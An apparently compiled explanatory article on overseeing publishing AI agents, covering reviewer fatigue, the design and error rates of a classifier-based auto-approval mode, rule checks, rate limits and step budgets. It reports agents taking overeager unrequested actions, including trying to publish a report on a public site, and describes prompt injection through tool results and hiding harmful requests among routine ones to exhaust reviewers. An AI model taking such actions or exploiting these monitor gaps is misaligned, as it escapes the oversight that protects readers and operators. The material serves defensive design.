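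Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients have a task closer to an editor's. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted answers, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. The medical reference service epocrates reports that they submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors sufficiently. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. They had only 18 short texts to read, all in their own field, so fatigue is unlikely to explain most of the misses.

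Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who correct a note about their own patient can compare it with what they remember, but an editor on the railway blog has no memory of the timetable. Errors were also common in those notes, which gives a reader a reason to stay alert. Good checking takes time. In one simulation that the paper cites, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft, three times the 90 seconds available per post in the railway example. Omissions remained especially hard to spot.

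A newsroom study offers some support for having a second reviewer. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists used AI to turn articles into short videos, and an editor then checked the results. The editor found 15 major problems that the creators had let through, each serious enough to require reshooting the whole video, and attributed 11 of them to the AI. This surprised the editor, because journalists are trained to be critical. The count doesn't include any problems the editor also missed.

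Some errors reach readers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 online articles from 1,500 newspapers with a tool that detects AI-written text. The tool flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. In a factuality analysis, flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain claims that a model had made up. The audit can't show whether an editor read those articles carelessly or nobody read them at all.

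### What a study of editors would need

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many errors editors catch when they approve an agent's posts all day. Such a study could plant known errors, as Litvak did in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). Litvak put 100 errors in ten psychology papers for AI systems to review, and the best system found 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak didn't measure false positives, but a study of editors should, since an editor who rejects everything would catch every error.

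The editors would have to work on their own site for a full shift, with errors about as rare as in normal work. The researchers would plant wrong facts, omissions and wrong settings, such as the wrong mailing list, at random points in the day. Random timing would help them separate the effects of tiredness from differences between editors. The software would also need to block any planted error that an editor approved, so that no passenger saw it.

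Measuring how many errors editors catch takes a long time because errors are rare. To estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 100 planted errors. If 2% of posts are wrong, the editors have to read 5,000 posts, which takes 125 hours at 40 posts an hour. Comparing mornings with afternoons would take even longer. Researchers could save time by planting errors more often, but the editors might then become more alert than they would be at work.

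### When more requests lower safety

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests may let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this effect. In the model, software gives each action of a coding agent a risk score, runs the low-scoring actions automatically and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability r, the probability of catching a harmful action, depends on the number of requests already reviewed, ℓ:

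r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action up to a load of 25 requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches its floor of 20% at 65 requests.

The software can therefore err in two directions. If it sends too few actions to the reviewer, harmful ones run unseen. If it sends too many, routine requests use up the reviewer's attention before the harmful ones arrive. In the simulation, the safest setting was always below full review:

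| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Harmful actions let through at that share | Harmful actions let through when the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewed anything in this simulation. Turan chose the slope and floor of the reliability curve, and assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect and that reliability never recovers, even after a break. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, and Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that reviewing everything can be worse follows from the assumption that people tire. Turan calls for a human study to measure the real curve.

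Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, as the model assumes, but even their early catch rate of 17% was below Turan's floor for an exhausted reviewer. If a site kept such reviewers as fresh as they were at the start, they would still miss five out of six dangerous commands, so reducing fatigue helps only to the extent that a fresh reviewer is good at the task.

Turan's formula also applies to the railway's 240 posts a day. With a capacity of 25, an editor who reads every post catches about 35% of the errors, so 3.1 of the 4.8 wrong posts go out. If an automated check instead selects 60 posts for the editor and publishes the rest directly, the editor catches 79% of the errors in those 60. About two wrong posts go out if the selection contains three quarters of the day's errors. But if it contains less than about 44% of them, fewer wrong posts go out when the editor reads everything,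 despite the fatigue. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding a harmful request among many routine ones.

### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Microsoft has argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. But in one group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. The sessions were probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a full day.

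A third group in the experiment set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or publishing. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, and they usually said yes. Some had stated before the session that the agent should never take a particular action. When 56 such actions came up as requests, they approved 24. Of the 31 people in this group who saw the request for the public post, 15 approved it. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. For a publisher, a firm "never" on certain mailing lists or pages at least doesn't depend on the editor's mood when a request arrives.

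Another proposal is to ask users to approve the plan before the agent acts. According to Wang and colleagues, the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they begin, but leaves future studies to test whether this improves decisions. The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but nobody has shown that they catch more of the harmful ones.

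Previews that show what an action will do have somewhat better support. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. Such reports can't show how often a better preview would have prevented the damage. In the consent ledger experiment, a more direct test, volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more of the facts.

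A preview won't reveal a false statement in a well-written post. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent. It recommends giving them the evidence, information about uncertainty and clear criteria. The railway could show the relevant timetable row beside each departure time, so the editor can compare them without opening another page. This seems sensible, but its effect on editors is untested.

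*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people reviewing AI suggestions, found that participants who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. If the same holds for a publishing gate, that is a reason not to make editors rewrite every post they reject, since approving a post would then be the quickest way to finish. Sceptics of AI also caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts did, so the colleague who most wanted the publishing agent may be the wrong person to check its posts.

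## Automated checks in place of a person

Anthropic's auto mode is a well-documented example of software that approves an agent's actions in place of a person. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic built it for coding agents, and almost all of the measurements concern commands and files. A publisher could copy most of the design, but the error rates are much harder to apply to publishing.

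### How auto mode decides

When Claude requests a tool call in auto mode, the harness goes through a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. It applies the user's own deny, allow and ask rules. An ask rule still holds the call for the user, even in auto mode.
2. If no rule matches, it runs calls that only read something and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the call.
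4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way. After repeated blocks, the harness goes back to asking the user.

File edits pass at step 2 because a programmer can inspect and undo them later. Auto mode also ignores very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. On the railway blog, searches and edits to saved drafts would pass at step 2, and "publish post" would go to the classifier.

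The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. This stage is fast and uses little compute, but it flags many harmless calls. Only the flagged calls go to the second stage, where the model receives the same input and reasons step by step before giving a verdict. The second stage can release harmless calls, but dangerous calls that the first stage allowed never reach it.

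The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose. Some block an action whatever the user has requested, while others block it unless the user asked for exactly that action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

One default rule for publishing blocks content that would give other people sensitive details, such as email addresses or internal code names, unless the user authorised those details for that recipient. Anthropic describes a related case from its own offices. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied the call and asked the user what to do.

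Users can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier blocks matching actions. But compaction of the conversation can remove the limit, just as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, the harness blocks the action.

### What the classifier reads

The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results.

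An agent about to do something dangerous may produce a persuasive argument that the user has already approved it, and a classifier that reads the argument may accept it. Prompt injections arrive through tool results. If a web page contains a planted instruction, a classifier that never receives the page can't follow it.

Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs on a set of overeager actions, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier did worse when it also read the explanations and tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

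Removing the tool results prevents the classifier from checking where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation for code, but it matters more in publishing. Suppose the railway's agent reads a timetable that has "23:40" and writes "23:10" in its post. The timetable is a tool result, so the classifier receives the post without the timetable that would expose the error.

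A publisher that wants its classifier to check facts therefore has to supply the sources separately, where neither the agent nor an outside web page can alter them. Claude Code lets a developer's hook attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier treats the note as information from the application. The railway could use such a note to supply the relevant row from its timetable database.

The agent still reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if one appears to contain a planted instruction. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to injection.

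### The first published error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

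The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Because it can only release flagged calls, it could not have added false alarms or caught more dangerous actions, so only the size of the two changes is a finding.

A 17% miss rate on the 52 overeager actions is about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This is enough to conclude that auto mode misses a noticeable share of such actions, but not to rank it against a rival that misses 12% or to show that a new version has improved by a few points.

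Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. A system usually does better on the cases it was tuned on than on new ones, so 17% may be optimistic. On the other hand, the classifier then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default has since moved to Sonnet 5.

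In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. Editors can be just as vague. "Get the timetable news ready for Friday" might mean a draft or a published post. A publisher can avoid this by having the gate check for a stored approval of that exact post, so that no model has to infer consent from a conversation.

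Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks before the second test, and it warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Error rates alone don't reveal how often a block is justified. That also depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful, and the classifier has the March error rates:

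| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful actions | 41 or 42 | 8 or 9 |
| 9,950 harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,910 |

About half of the blocks are correct. The first stage alone would miss only three harmful actions but would block about 846 harmless ones, so only about one in 19 of its blocks would be correct. The second stage therefore prevents roughly 800 false blocks but lets through five more harmful actions. Because the 17% comes from a small sample, the number of misses could be anywhere from about five to 15.

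If only five of the 10,000 actions are harmful, the same classifier still blocks about 40 harmless ones but only four harmful ones, so about nine out of ten blocks are mistakes.

A check is hard to judge by how often it blocks something, because it sometimes blocks harmless calls too. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto's engineers say the blocks made sense to them, which is better evidence than the count, although it comes from customers Anthropic chose to feature.

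The March error rates are for dangerous commands, and a classifier has much less evidence for spotting a wrong departure time. If a check achieved the same rates on the railway blog, it would stop four of the 4.8 wrong posts among the day's 240 and hold back about one good post.

A publisher also has to decide what happens after a block. Auto mode returns the call to the agent to try something safer, which suits code because a different command may be harmless. A writing agent may rephrase the sentence and submit it again. If a check misses 17% of bad posts and each new version gets an independent verdict, a bad post has a 43% chance of passing within three attempts. Verdicts on similar texts are not independent in practice, so the figure would probably be lower. Still, it is safer to send a blocked post to an editor, or to require new evidence before the agent can resubmit it.

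### The comparison of flagged sessions

The tests so far used selected actions. Anthropic's evidence from everyday use comes from comparing flagged sessions, where severe unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a company's live database, and 10 for leaking all of the company's source code.

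Harm scoring 7 or higher counted as severe, but the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from account holders who had agreed to let the company use their data.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. A difference in those counts could explain the whole gap. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and six severe cases, the two would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including every severe case, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often if, for instance, an attempt that auto mode had already blocked were enough to get a session flagged.

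The two groups probably did different work as well. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and verifies each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. An agent has far more chances to delete something important in sessions like his. If many users do the same, manual approval will look worse because people use it for the more dangerous jobs. The comparison therefore can't establish whether auto mode has a real advantage.

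### Checking posts with rules

A publisher can check several properties of a post without a language model:

| Check | What the software does | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Compares the site, account and mailing list with a list of permitted ones | The wrong article on the right list |
| Links | Requests each address and blocks the post if a page is missing | A working link to a page that doesn't support the sentence |
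| Duplicates | Compares the text with earlier posts | The same story in new words |
| Banned terms | Searches for listed words and phrases | An insult made of ordinary words |

The destination check is the most dependable of these, because a mailing list is either permitted or not. The duplicate check needs a similarity threshold, and two notices about weekend engineering work may be almost identical and both correct. A check for banned terms can also block correct notices. For example, if a railway bans the word "strike" to keep its agent away from labour disputes, the agent can't tell passengers that trains are cancelled because of a strike.

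These checks need code that reads the post. The permission rules built into an agent product usually match a command, a file path or a web domain, so they can't enforce a rule about content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write into Claude Code's instruction files with the product's built-in controls. It gives the example "never commit secrets", which no permission pattern can check. The paper estimates by automated count that built-in controls cover 16.6% of the rules, but its human labels suggest the true share is lower. A publisher should expect a similar gap for rules such as "never name a passenger" and run its own content checks in a hook before the "publish post" call.

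Rules can check some facts too. If the agent has to enter each departure time in a separate field with the train number, ordinary software can check them against the timetable database. This catches every mismatch in those fields, such as 23:10 entered for 23:40, and costs almost nothing to run. It doesn't check times the agent mentions in running text, and it can't detect when the database is out of date.

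### Truth, defamation and tone

A publisher needs a model or a person to check claims in free text. A model can list the factual claims in a draft, find a source for each, and compare the two. Errors can get through if the model overlooks a claim, retrieves an old page, or accepts a source that only roughly agrees. The model also can't catch an important omission this way, such as a cancelled train the agent failed to mention, because there is no claim to look up.

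Anthropic's error rates don't cover this kind of checking. Litvak's test comes closer, although it used psychology papers rather than web posts. The best AI system in that test found 71 of 100 planted errors. The test gives no false positive rate, so the next calculation uses an invented one of 10%.

With these rates, a check on the railway's 240 daily posts would stop 3.4 of the 4.8 wrong ones and let 1.4 through. It would also hold about 24 good posts. An editor would need about 40 minutes to review the held posts, instead of six hours to read every post. But only about one held post in eight would contain an error, and the editor might start to release them out of habit. A false positive rate of 2% would help a good deal, since the check would then hold fewer than five good posts a day.

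Errors can also cluster in ways the average doesn't show, because a check that accepts one post based on a misread timetable will probably accept the others too. The risk is greater if the same model writes and checks the posts, because it may misread the timetable the same way twice. Using a different model for the check might help, and comparing the posts with the original database would help more.

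Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, is even harder to detect. The checker would have to establish whether the statement is true, often from evidence that isn't online, and whether readers can work out who it is about. It is more realistic to have the model flag every post that accuses an identifiable person or company of wrongdoing, and let an editor decide. The railway blog should rarely need such posts, so even a cautious filter would hold few posts for review.

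Whether a post's tone is appropriate depends on circumstances outside the text. A joke about slow trains may be fine one day and cruel the next, after an accident on the line. A model that receives only the post will give the same answer on both days. The publisher could add the day's news to the model's input, or hold all light-hearted posts after a serious incident.

### Rollout, and where people still decide

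Auto mode spread quickly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it began as a research preview for one type of subscription on 24 March 2026 and opened to all Claude Code users on 10 July. In August, it became the default for new sessions on several plans. By October, Anthropic (2026) had also turned it on by default in Claude Science, where it covers calls to connected services. On 22 October, the company announced that it would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

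This extension brings auto mode closer to publishing, because people use these apps for email, documents and websites as well as code. But the safety data Anthropic published with the August decision are specific to Claude Code. The company says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how well the check works on an email or a post.

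Anthropic's advice is more cautious than its defaults. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For browser tasks involving money, important files or "messages sent as you", Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* tells users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider approving each action manually. The same advice would seem to apply to a post on a company's blog, since it is a message sent as the company.

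Some users of auto mode had already made this distinction. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Vorwerck presents both as satisfied customers, so their caution probably doesn't come from a general distrust of auto mode.

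Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a similar check that may suit publishers better. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and anything sensitive went to a person on Slack. In a publisher's version, rules would block clear violations, a model would release the posts it judges harmless, and an editor would receive the rest.

A publisher can test such a check before relying on it. In November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Approvals, which approves code changes under a policy that the customer writes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends most customers run it in an observe-only mode at first. The railway could do the same, with the check recording what it would have blocked while an editor still reads every post. About 100 wrong posts would pass through in three weeks. The editor will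 miss some of them, and errors that the check also misses will go unrecorded, so the railway would have to plant some known errors to find out how often both miss one.

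## Step budgets and rate limits

Editors and classifiers both let some bad posts through. Step budgets and rate limits apply regardless of a post's content and cap how much an agent can do before somebody notices a fault, whether the cause is the model, the prompt or an outdated timetable.

### What a budget can count

| Cap on | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Model turns | An agent going back and forth between two sources all night | Several tool calls in one turn |
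| Tool calls | Endless searching and editing | One call that publishes many items |
| Tokens | Very long reasoning and huge documents | A short, harmful post |
| Money | A surprise bill from the model or a paid service | Any number of cheap posts |
| Elapsed time | A run that hangs until its news is stale | A burst of posts in the first minute |
| Posts per hour | A flood of posts | A slow stream of bad posts over a weekend |
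| Posts in total | A slow stream that nobody notices | The whole allowance in one burst |

Caps on turns, tokens and money mostly protect the operator's finances, and only caps on posts directly protect readers. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's internal budget, mainly tokens, and its external budget, the resources its actions use up in the world, such as money, time or warehouse space. By that definition, a published post counts against the external budget, and a token cap doesn't measure it.

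Suppose the railway's publishing tool accepts a list of posts. The agent can write 500 station notices into a file and publish them all with one call. This uses only one turn and one tool call, so a cap of ten on either won't stop it. To stop it, the harness has to read the call's arguments and count all 500 posts against the budget. It can also give more weight to actions that reach more people. A newsletter to 10,000 subscribers might count as ten ordinary posts.

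A cap on posts per run resets with each run. If a scheduler starts a new run every ten minutes and each run may publish five posts, the site can receive 30 posts an hour even though every run stays within its cap. The whole account therefore needs a limit, which the harness stores outside any single run.

### Counters and token buckets

A run budget needs only a counter. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a paper on agents that search under a fixed budget, tracks two numbers, the remaining tool calls and the remaining output tokens. For tool calls, the update after each step is:

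remaining calls after the step = remaining calls before it − cost of the step

A publisher's harness can check the remaining budget before each call. If the call would use more units than remain, the harness blocks it. Otherwise the harness subtracts the units and then runs the call. The order matters because the harness may crash between the two operations. If it subtracts first, a crash wastes those units, but if it publishes first, a crash leaves the post uncounted.

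In the paper, a successful tool call counts as 1 against the budget and a failed call counts as 0. A publisher should count failed calls too, because an agent that keeps sending a broken call would otherwise never exhaust its budget, and a call that returns an error may still have published something. Token caps are less exact because nobody knows the length of the model's next answer in advance. The harness can reserve a maximum number of tokens before each answer or accept a small overrun.

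The usual method for a rate limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits to act and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models read. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r new ones per hour until it is full. Each post uses one permit, and if the bucket is empty, the post waits. At the start of any period of t hours the bucket contains at most b permits, and at most r × t more arrive during it. Therefore:

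posts in t hours ≤ b + r × t

With b = 5 and r = 10 an hour, the agent can publish at most 15 posts in one hour and 85 in an eight-hour day. After a quiet spell, it can publish five posts at once, then one every six minutes. This burst is useful when several lines fail at the same time. If the bucket held only one permit, the fifth cancellation notice would wait 24 minutes.

A simpler limiter resets its post count every hour on the hour. With a limit of ten, the agent can publish ten posts at 10:59 and another ten at 11:00. The bucket would release five of these 20 posts and hold the rest.

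Strict limits delay posts on a busy site. The railway's agent drafts 240 posts a day, so with this bucket at least 155 would still be queued at closing time.

### Sub-agents and retries

Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task. If an agent with a cap of 20 tool calls starts four helpers and each gets its own cap of 20, the group can make 100 calls. The harness can prevent this by keeping one counter for the whole group or by having the parent give each helper a share of its remaining budget. A shared counter leaves fewer calls unused, but one helper stuck in a loop can use up the whole budget. Separate shares limit how many calls that helper can use, though some helpers will run out while others have calls left.

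A shared counter also has to handle simultaneous requests. If two helpers check the counter when one post is left, both may publish. The database can prevent this by checking the counter and subtracting from it in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.

According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), the same loop continues when one agent hands a task over to another, so both agents' turns count towards one limit. A helper that an agent calls as a tool may not share this limit. It can inherit the run's configuration, but the turn limit is a separate setting in Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0. A developer should test whether the helper's turns count towards its parent's limit before relying on a shared limit.

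Retries can break a limit in another way. Suppose the harness sends a request to publish a post, the website publishes it, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The harness can't tell this failure from one where the request never reached the site. If it tries again, readers may get the same post twice.

The remedy is the same as for a crash after approval: an identifier that the publishing service accepts only once. Engineers call it an idempotency key, and it works like this:

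1. The harness creates a key for the post and saves it before the first attempt.
2. It sends the key with the call.
3. If the publishing service has never received the key, it publishes the post and stores the result under the key.
4. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result and publishes nothing.

The retry has to use the same key. This is easy when the harness repeats a call by itself, but after an error the model may also generate a second call for the same post in its next turn. A harness that makes a new key for every tool call would treat this as a new post. Tying the key to the approved draft is safer.

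If the service doesn't support such keys, the harness can create a draft and then change its status to "published". Repeating the status change still leaves only one page, although any email to subscribers needs separate protection against duplicates. After some retries, OpenAI's toolkit also tries to remove duplicate entries from a locally stored conversation, but this can't withdraw a second post.

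### What happens at the limit

The simplest response when an agent exhausts its budget is to stop the run. In version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's toolkit, a run gets ten turns by default, and an eleventh raises a MaxTurnsExceeded error. Anthropic's toolkit has no turn limit unless the developer sets one. LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents as a network of steps, raises a similar error when the steps run out, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. Developers can change its limit with the recursion_limit setting.

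Ten steps in LangGraph may allow less work than ten turns in OpenAI's toolkit. The example in LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* uses one step to decide and another to act, so ten steps allow only five rounds. An operator who copies a step or turn limit from one framework to the other may halve or double the real budget.

A hard stop can also lose work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that an agent hit the limit after apparently completing some of its work, and that neither the final output nor the last tool result could be retrieved. This is one user's account, but if the railway blog's agent had published three of five notices and the record was lost in the same way, the next run might publish those three again. The harness should therefore log each post as soon as it goes out.

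Saving a draft is usually better. LangGraph can count the remaining steps, so the developer can return the work so far before the error occurs. With two steps left, the railway's agent could stop searching and save what it has, with a note on what is missing. OpenAI's toolkit offers a handler that replaces the error with a prepared answer. The documentation's example is an apology that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit. If a site automatically publishes every final answer, its readers will see the apology. An unfinished draft could be published the same way, so the harness should mark it as incomplete and keep it out of the publishing queue.

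The third option is for the agent to ask a person for more budget. The version of *Running agents* on OpenAI's developer site treats reaching the turn limit as a failure, but treats a request for human approval as a pause, after which the run resumes. A developer who wants the agent to ask for more turns should therefore probably make it ask before it reaches the limit.

A person asked to grant extra turns needs to know whether the agent is making progress. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* says that an infinite loop often causes the error, but that complex tasks can reach the default limit without one. Showing the last few tool calls would help, since an agent alternating between the same two searches is easy to recognise. Requests for extra turns should also be rare, because people who approve more than 90% of permission prompts will probably approve most of these requests as well.

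An agent that reaches its hourly limit on posts can publish the rest later. If it reaches its limit on total posts, somebody should read what it has published before raising that limit.

### Telling the agent what is left

An agent that doesn't know its budget may be in the middle of a search when the harness cuts it off. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They first advised the agent on how to use a large or small budget, then added a short note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining.

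Most of their experiments concerned web search, but they also ran a coding agent on 500 software repair tasks. The last column of this table divides the average token cost by the share of tasks solved:

| Cap on tool calls | Agent told its budget | Tasks solved | Token cost per task | Token cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 36.8% | 18.5¢ | 50¢ |
| 50 | Yes | 55.4% | 18.9¢ | 34¢ |
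| 60 | No | 53.2% | 20.4¢ | 38¢ |
| 70 | No | 63.0% | 21.6¢ | 34¢ |
| 70 | Yes | 70.0% | 23.3¢ | 33¢ |

At a cap of 50 calls, the note raised the share of solved tasks by 18.6 percentage points, far more than chance would explain with 500 tasks. It helped less at a cap of 70, where fewer runs were short of calls. At the lower cap, the informed agents used about 46 calls on average, the same as the others, but apparently used them in a way that left a finished repair at the end.

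The gains in web search were much smaller. One model's accuracy on a difficult set of questions rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, with a margin of about 1.2 points on each figure. But results improved for all three models tested, on all three sets of questions. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may depend less on such a note.

A publisher could copy the note for research steps, but it is less clear that an agent should know how many posts it may still publish. The researchers told the agent in their note to make the best use of its resources, and at the cap of 70 the informed agents made slightly more calls than the others. Extra calls do little harm in a search task, but an agent that knows it has twelve posts left today on the railway blog might try to use them all, even with little to announce. The experiments didn't test this, but the rate limit works just as well if the agent doesn't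 know the number.

Agents find it harder to predict how much budget they will need. Lin and colleagues recorded runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web search, software repair and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model, which at every turn had to give a range for how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible.

In every setting, all five models guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. So if the railway's agent asks for three more turns, it will probably need more than three, or fail anyway.

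Although these warnings came late, a harness that stopped each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues calculated these savings from recorded runs, without stopping any live agents. The savings were close to zero in web search, where runs ended before a warning could help. Warnings would probably save just as little on posts that take three or four turns.

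### Choosing a cap

A good cap stops runs that have gone wrong and rarely interrupts the others. The railway can find one in its own logs:

1. Run the agent for a week or two under a generous cap and record how many tool calls each run makes.
2. Keep only the runs that ended in a post an editor accepted. Failed runs often contain loops, which would push the cap too high.
3. Find the number of calls that covers, say, 99% of the successful runs, and add a small margin.
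4. Repeat this when the model, the prompt or the tools change.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 successful runs needed at most 12 calls, 990 needed at most 20, and the longest needed 34. If each post takes one run, a cap of 12 would leave about 12 of the day's 240 posts unfinished, and a cap of 20 would leave two or three. Saving a draft at the limit keeps most of the work, but an editor has to finish the post.

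Old logs can mislead if the agent already had a tight cap when it produced them. With a cap of 10 calls, no successful run can have used 12, so 10 will look sufficient even if some tasks need more.

Changing the model can matter as much as changing the task. In the web search experiments of Liu and colleagues, the agent used up a budget of 50 searches on only 0.8% of questions when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on 14.2% when it ran on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures include failed runs, so they indicate how often a cap would apply but not how much good work would be lost. For the larger model, doubling the cap to 100 raised accuracy only from 12.4% to 12.6%.

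On the coding tasks, lowering the cap from 70 to 50 for agents that didn't know their budget reduced the token cost per task by 14%, but the share of solved tasks fell from 63.0% to 36.8%. Each solved task therefore cost almost 50% more, because the operator still paid for the runs that the cap cut short.

Logs of successful runs are less useful for setting a cap on posts, because they show how many posts the agent normally produces but not how many bad ones the railway could tolerate on its worst day.

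### The exposure bound

That worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose every post is bad, perhaps because the agent is working from last year's timetable. If the agent publishes r posts an hour and it takes T hours to detect the fault and stop publication, then:

bad posts ≤ r × T

An agent that posts 30 times an hour can publish 60 bad posts in two hours. A cap of ten an hour reduces this to 20. With the token bucket above, the maximum is 25, since five permits may already have accumulated when the fault begins. T also includes the time needed to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent.

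On an ordinary day, with 2% of posts wrong, only about one of those 60 would contain an error. The lower cap prevents up to 40 bad posts on a rare bad day, but it also means 160 fewer posts every eight-hour day. The railway could get the same bound of 20 at full speed by cutting the detection time from two hours to 40 minutes. If that is feasible, it is likely to be the better choice. Faster detection may not be feasible at night, because nobody is reading the site. An agent that starts to fail at ten in the evening can publish 100 bad posts by eight in the morning, even at ten an hour.

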